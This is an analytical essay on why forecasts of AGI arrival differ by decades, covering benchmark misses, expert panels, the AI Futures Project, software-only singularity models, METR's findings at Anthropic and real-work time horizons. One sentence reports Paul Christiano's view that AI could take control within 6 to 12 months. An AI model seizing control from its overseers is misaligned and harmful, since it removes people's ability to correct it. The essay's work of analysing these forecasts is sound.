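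People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades, disagreed mainly about how much can be inferred from benchmarks about progress toward HLMI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many simultaneous tasks and millions of lines of code. A forecaster who predicts the RE-Bench score exactly has shown that they understand how fast AI is improving at such problems, but they may still be wrong about how much work remains after AI has mastered them.

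The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, since participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction risk. That result concerns risks rather than dates, but the tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The outcome will be better evidence about AGI dates than the answer to any of the benchmark questions.

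The number of recent misses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the tournament, experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one, but the same improvements in language models produced all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by only about three to one.

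The misses of 2025 and 2026 have a common cause as well. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and a forecaster who made that choice was too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and much else. The three benchmark misses are therefore little more evidence than a single miss would be. They are a good reason to expect the same groups to underestimate progress again next year if the trend continues, but they are weak evidence about whether it will continue until 2035.

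No one can use the size of these errors to correct an AGI date, either. The researchers surveyed in 2024 overestimated the wait for the mathematics result about 17-fold. In October 2023, AI researchers expected HLMI in 2047, a little over 23 years away. Dividing that wait by 17 would put HLMI in early 2025, but it didn't arrive then. Their date for HLMI may still be much too late, but we can't infer by how much from the mathematics result.

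Forecasts of broad economic effects did better. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes they were right. Both are easier to forecast over a short period because they usually change slowly and adoption takes time. A forecaster could do well by assuming little would change, as the simple rule did in the 2022 tournament.

Measures more closely tied to the AI companies changed much faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

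The correct forecasts about GDP aren't evidence for late AGI dates over early ones, because people who expected AGI early made them too. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have made the same forecast for the economy of 2026.

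## Why forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades

The results so far fit both early and late dates for AGI, so they have done little to reduce disagreement among forecasters. For example, in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

| | Expert panel | AI Futures Project |
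|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Date | Median of 2050 | "Likely" in 2027 |
| Work the AI must do | At least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research |
| Test | Most panelists agree that a commercially available system qualifies | A company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI researchers |
| Condition | AGI arrives before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
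| Date of the forecast | April 20 to May 11 | November 10 |

The 23-year gap has several causes. They overlap, so the years that each could explain don't add up to 23.

### The target and the conditions

AI research is one desk job among hundreds, so AI could take it over long before passing the panel's test. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast something close to that test, an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their median dates are probably within a couple of years of 2027. Switching to the panel's target therefore closes very little of the gap between their dates and the panel's.

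The panel's forecast can be adjusted more, because its test requires a commercial release and a majority vote. In 25 interviews, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for keeping them internal were that a release would help competitors and that chips serving customers can't run the company's own experiments. If the release and vote together take five years, the panel's forecast for the capability itself is about 2045.

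Assuming that nobody slows AI down also makes a forecast earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out. The overall chance is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, which moves the median past the end of 2027. The panel's question has no such condition, so its experts had to allow for pauses and wars.

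Together, these differences might explain five to eight years of the gap. They would explain much more if panelists think AI could automate AI research decades before most other desk work, but their spring answers don't show whether they do. The institute sends the panel new questions every month, so it could ask for the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher and have answers early in 2027. If the panelists say 2030, most of the gap comes from the two groups forecasting different things, and both could be right. An answer of 2045 would mean they disagree with Lifland and colleagues about when AI could automate AI research.

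### Six months of new evidence

The panelists answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Forecasts in this field can look old within weeks. On January 14, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The record was then about five hours. By March 5, METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. (METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast after all, but it comes from harder tasks.)

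Judging by the AI Futures Project's own revisions, the evidence since May could explain only a small part of the gap. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo still gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so the November forecast moved Kokotajlo's date by about a year. Eli Lifland's date moved by at least two years. If both groups had forecast in the spring, they would still have been about two decades apart.

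Nobody knows how far the panel would have moved. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% of returning panelists changed their forecast of AI's impact by no more than one level on the ten-level scale. Another 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, which suggests slow movement. But AI researchers' median date for HLMI became 13 years earlier over the fourteen months around ChatGPT's release, so survey forecasts can change a lot in a striking year.

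Several well-known forecasters changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and sees a risk that AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. The next day, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. These people were largely reacting to METR's report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

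Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are moving in the right direction but is less sure of 2027, giving a Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance that year. Mowshowitz also doubts that METR's report should have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months. If that is right, many forecasters had the evidence earlier and discounted it. The panel's date may then reflect distrust of the companies more than a lack of information, in which case new facts alone wouldn't change it much.

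The institute can check this by repeating its AGI question. It repeated its question about AI's impact after nine months, and if it waits as long this time, it will have new AGI answers by February 2027. A median in the 2030s would show that much of the gap came from when the experts were asked. A median still near 2050 would show that they expect a long wait even after seeing the new evidence.

### Whether automated research feeds on itself

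Forecasts probably differ most on what happens once AI does most AI research. In November, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil traced most of the disagreement to the *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them so much more efficiently that it soon produces even better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

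Patel notes that both of them consider this a modest difference in probability, but it can produce a large difference in dates. Suppose a software-only singularity, if it comes, brings full automation by the start of 2029. Suppose also that without one, full automation has the same chance of arriving in every later year. To get Erdil's median of 2040 from a 20% chance of the singularity, that yearly chance has to be about 4%. Keeping it at 4% and changing only the chance of the singularity gives these medians:

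| Chance of a software-only singularity by 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2045 |
| 10% | 2042 |
| 20% | 2040 |
| 35% | 2035 |
| 50% | 2029 |

In this simple model, the feedback loop accounts for up to 16 years of the difference between forecasts. Someone who gives the loop no chance gets 2045, close to the panel's date, and someone who gives it a 50% chance gets 2029. The panel's median expert can't think the loop very likely, since the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

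One of the methods that Lifland and colleagues cite for the November forecast is a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year *if* a software-only singularity happens. Erdil could accept that model in full and still have a median of 2040, because its result is conditional on that singularity.

METR's finding at Anthropic supports the idea that AI is already speeding up research, but the singularity also requires the speedup to keep growing after people stop contributing, on roughly the same chips, while ideas get harder to find. A company could progress twice as fast for years without its speedup ever growing in this way.

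Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on a new model. It added that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

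These statements can be reconciled because AI can do much of the work of developing models without speeding up the whole process, for example if researchers then wait for chips. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI helps Google's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18. But those models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release more versions without learning faster how to build better ones. The October report seems to be better evidence because it addressed the overall pace directly.

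Google's report is harder to reconcile with METR's. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, which would fit METR's lower estimate when it included other developers' models. Or METR's figure may be too high, as some of its own alternative analyses suggest.

Field and colleagues' interviews help explain why researchers who accept that AI will do AI research still disagree about the result. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described roughly the same path, on which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work.

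Sixteen interviewees doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen interviewees, including optimists, distinguished running experiments from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. A model trained on all of them tends to learn what is typical, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the valuable ones.

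Owen and Bye (2026) measured this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They had leading models try to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had just published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the researchers' paper. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This is an early result from a single paper, and one invention is weak evidence of how well the models would do on average. But an AI that could replace a company's best researchers ought to do far better.

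Owen and Bye's test can help persuade one side, because they can repeat it with each new model and on other recent papers. If models match the human improvement on most of a dozen papers by the end of 2027, skeptics will have lost their main argument about ideas. If models are still near 15% at that point, a Superhuman AI Researcher has almost certainly not arrived, and Lifland and colleagues were wrong about the first step.

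Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees also named milestones in advance. One chose a 40-hour time horizon, which is about 0.6 of a doubling above METR's 27 hours. AI would reach it in January 2027 at the most recent pace, or in March at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Another chose a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, which Anthropic may already have if Cotra's estimate from METR's findings is right. Reaching either milestone wouldn't settle whether the loop sustains itself, but the interviewees who chose them should soon have to say whether they have changed their minds.

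### From checkable tasks to whole jobs

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, as Bot Mutiny notes, but most jobs also involve vague instructions, unfamiliar situations and other people. Forecasters who expect AI's success on well-specified tasks to extend quickly to such work predict early dates for AGI even without a software-only singularity.

Erdil has long doubted that AI will spread quickly. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, he debated *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy. People need years of study to do calculus, but almost everyone can find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had hardly any time to improve our ability to do calculus, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine.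 On this view, practical judgment and the ability to pursue a goal through unexpected problems may be among the last skills AI masters. There is also little recorded data on how people do such work, and what AI learns in one task doesn't always transfer to another.

This would explain why AI can solve famous mathematics problems before it can run an office. It also makes those solutions weak evidence that office work is next. The weakness of Erdil's argument is that it doesn't say how long the remaining skills will take, and his own dates have moved a good deal:

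| When Erdil gave the estimate | What AI must automate | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| 2025 | Literally everything people can do remotely | 2055 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |

The middle row comes from an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Patel described the wait as another 30 years, though Forethought gives Erdil's date as 2045. If "full automation" in 2026 includes physical work, Erdil's target became harder to reach even as his date moved 15 years earlier. He is skeptical about 2027 but has still shortened his timeline by two decades since 2023. He still disagrees with the panel, whose median is ten years later than his 2040 date.

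Kokotajlo accepts that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, but expects this and other limitations to disappear quickly once AI research speeds up. If AI researchers can find better learning methods within months, the skills that Erdil says AI lacks will delay AGI only slightly. But if AI needs years of data from real workplaces to learn those skills, automating AI research won't also automate other jobs.

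Measurements from inside AI companies now show how AI does on real work. Naam compared data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. Naam's figures imply that the tasks AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

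Part of the difference may come from the kind of task, since nobody checks beforehand that a real request is possible. If 15% of the requests are impossible as written, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If more than 20% are impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead.

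The growth of the real-work horizon matters more than its level. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. If real work trails the benchmarks by a constant 18 months, Naam's finding explains only a year and a half of the disagreement. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Going from 12 minutes to a work-month takes 9.7 doublings:

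| Real-work horizon doubles every | AI completes month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2032 |
| 12 months | Mid-2036 |

The choice of pace moves the date by about seven years here, and four months of data from one company can't determine it.

OpenAI and Google could publish the same measurement again in October 2027. At the latest pace METR has measured, OpenAI's figure would grow from 12 minutes to about two hours by then. If it does, AI's performance on real work is following its benchmark gains after a delay, and Naam should expect faster progress. If the figure is still below half an hour, Lifland and colleagues should doubt that AI able to automate all white-collar work is close, even if AI research has sped up a lot.

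Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An unfamiliar game is a good test of whether skills transfer. But Kokotajlo expects even more by then, so success wouldn't favor either forecast, and failure would suggest that both were too optimistic.

### Who answers

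Employees of AI companies tend to give earlier dates than academics, for at least three possible reasons. Employees may know more, people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, or working there may change what people are willing to say.

Field and colleagues heard all three explanations. One former company researcher said colleagues had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Others said strong believers leave universities for the companies. Skeptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

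The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Only seven of those interviewed worked at leading AI companies at the time, and nine were academics. The team recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, including connections from an AI safety training program. One author coded the interviews alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

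Other evidence suggests that affiliation explains only a few years of the gap between the two forecasts. Superforecasters on the panel, chosen for their accuracy rather than their jobs, gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, three years before the experts' date. Erdil works at a leading AI company but does not expect full automation until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which gives the earliest dates, is a forecasting group outside the AI companies.

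Access to information may matter more than who employs the forecaster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic as outsiders and came away convinced that progress had probably doubled in speed. That points to knowledge, rather than salaries or selection, as the explanation, although people who choose to work at METR were already taking the possibility seriously. Even with this access, METR says, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

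A similar assessment at Google DeepMind would be especially useful because the company itself reported no significant acceleration. If the assessment began in January 2027 and took as long as METR's work at Anthropic, the results could come out by April. If outsiders found a doubling there too, academics could no longer attribute the Anthropic result to one company's unusual data. If the outsiders instead confirmed Google's report, forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would have to explain why another leading company using much the same methods had hardly sped up.
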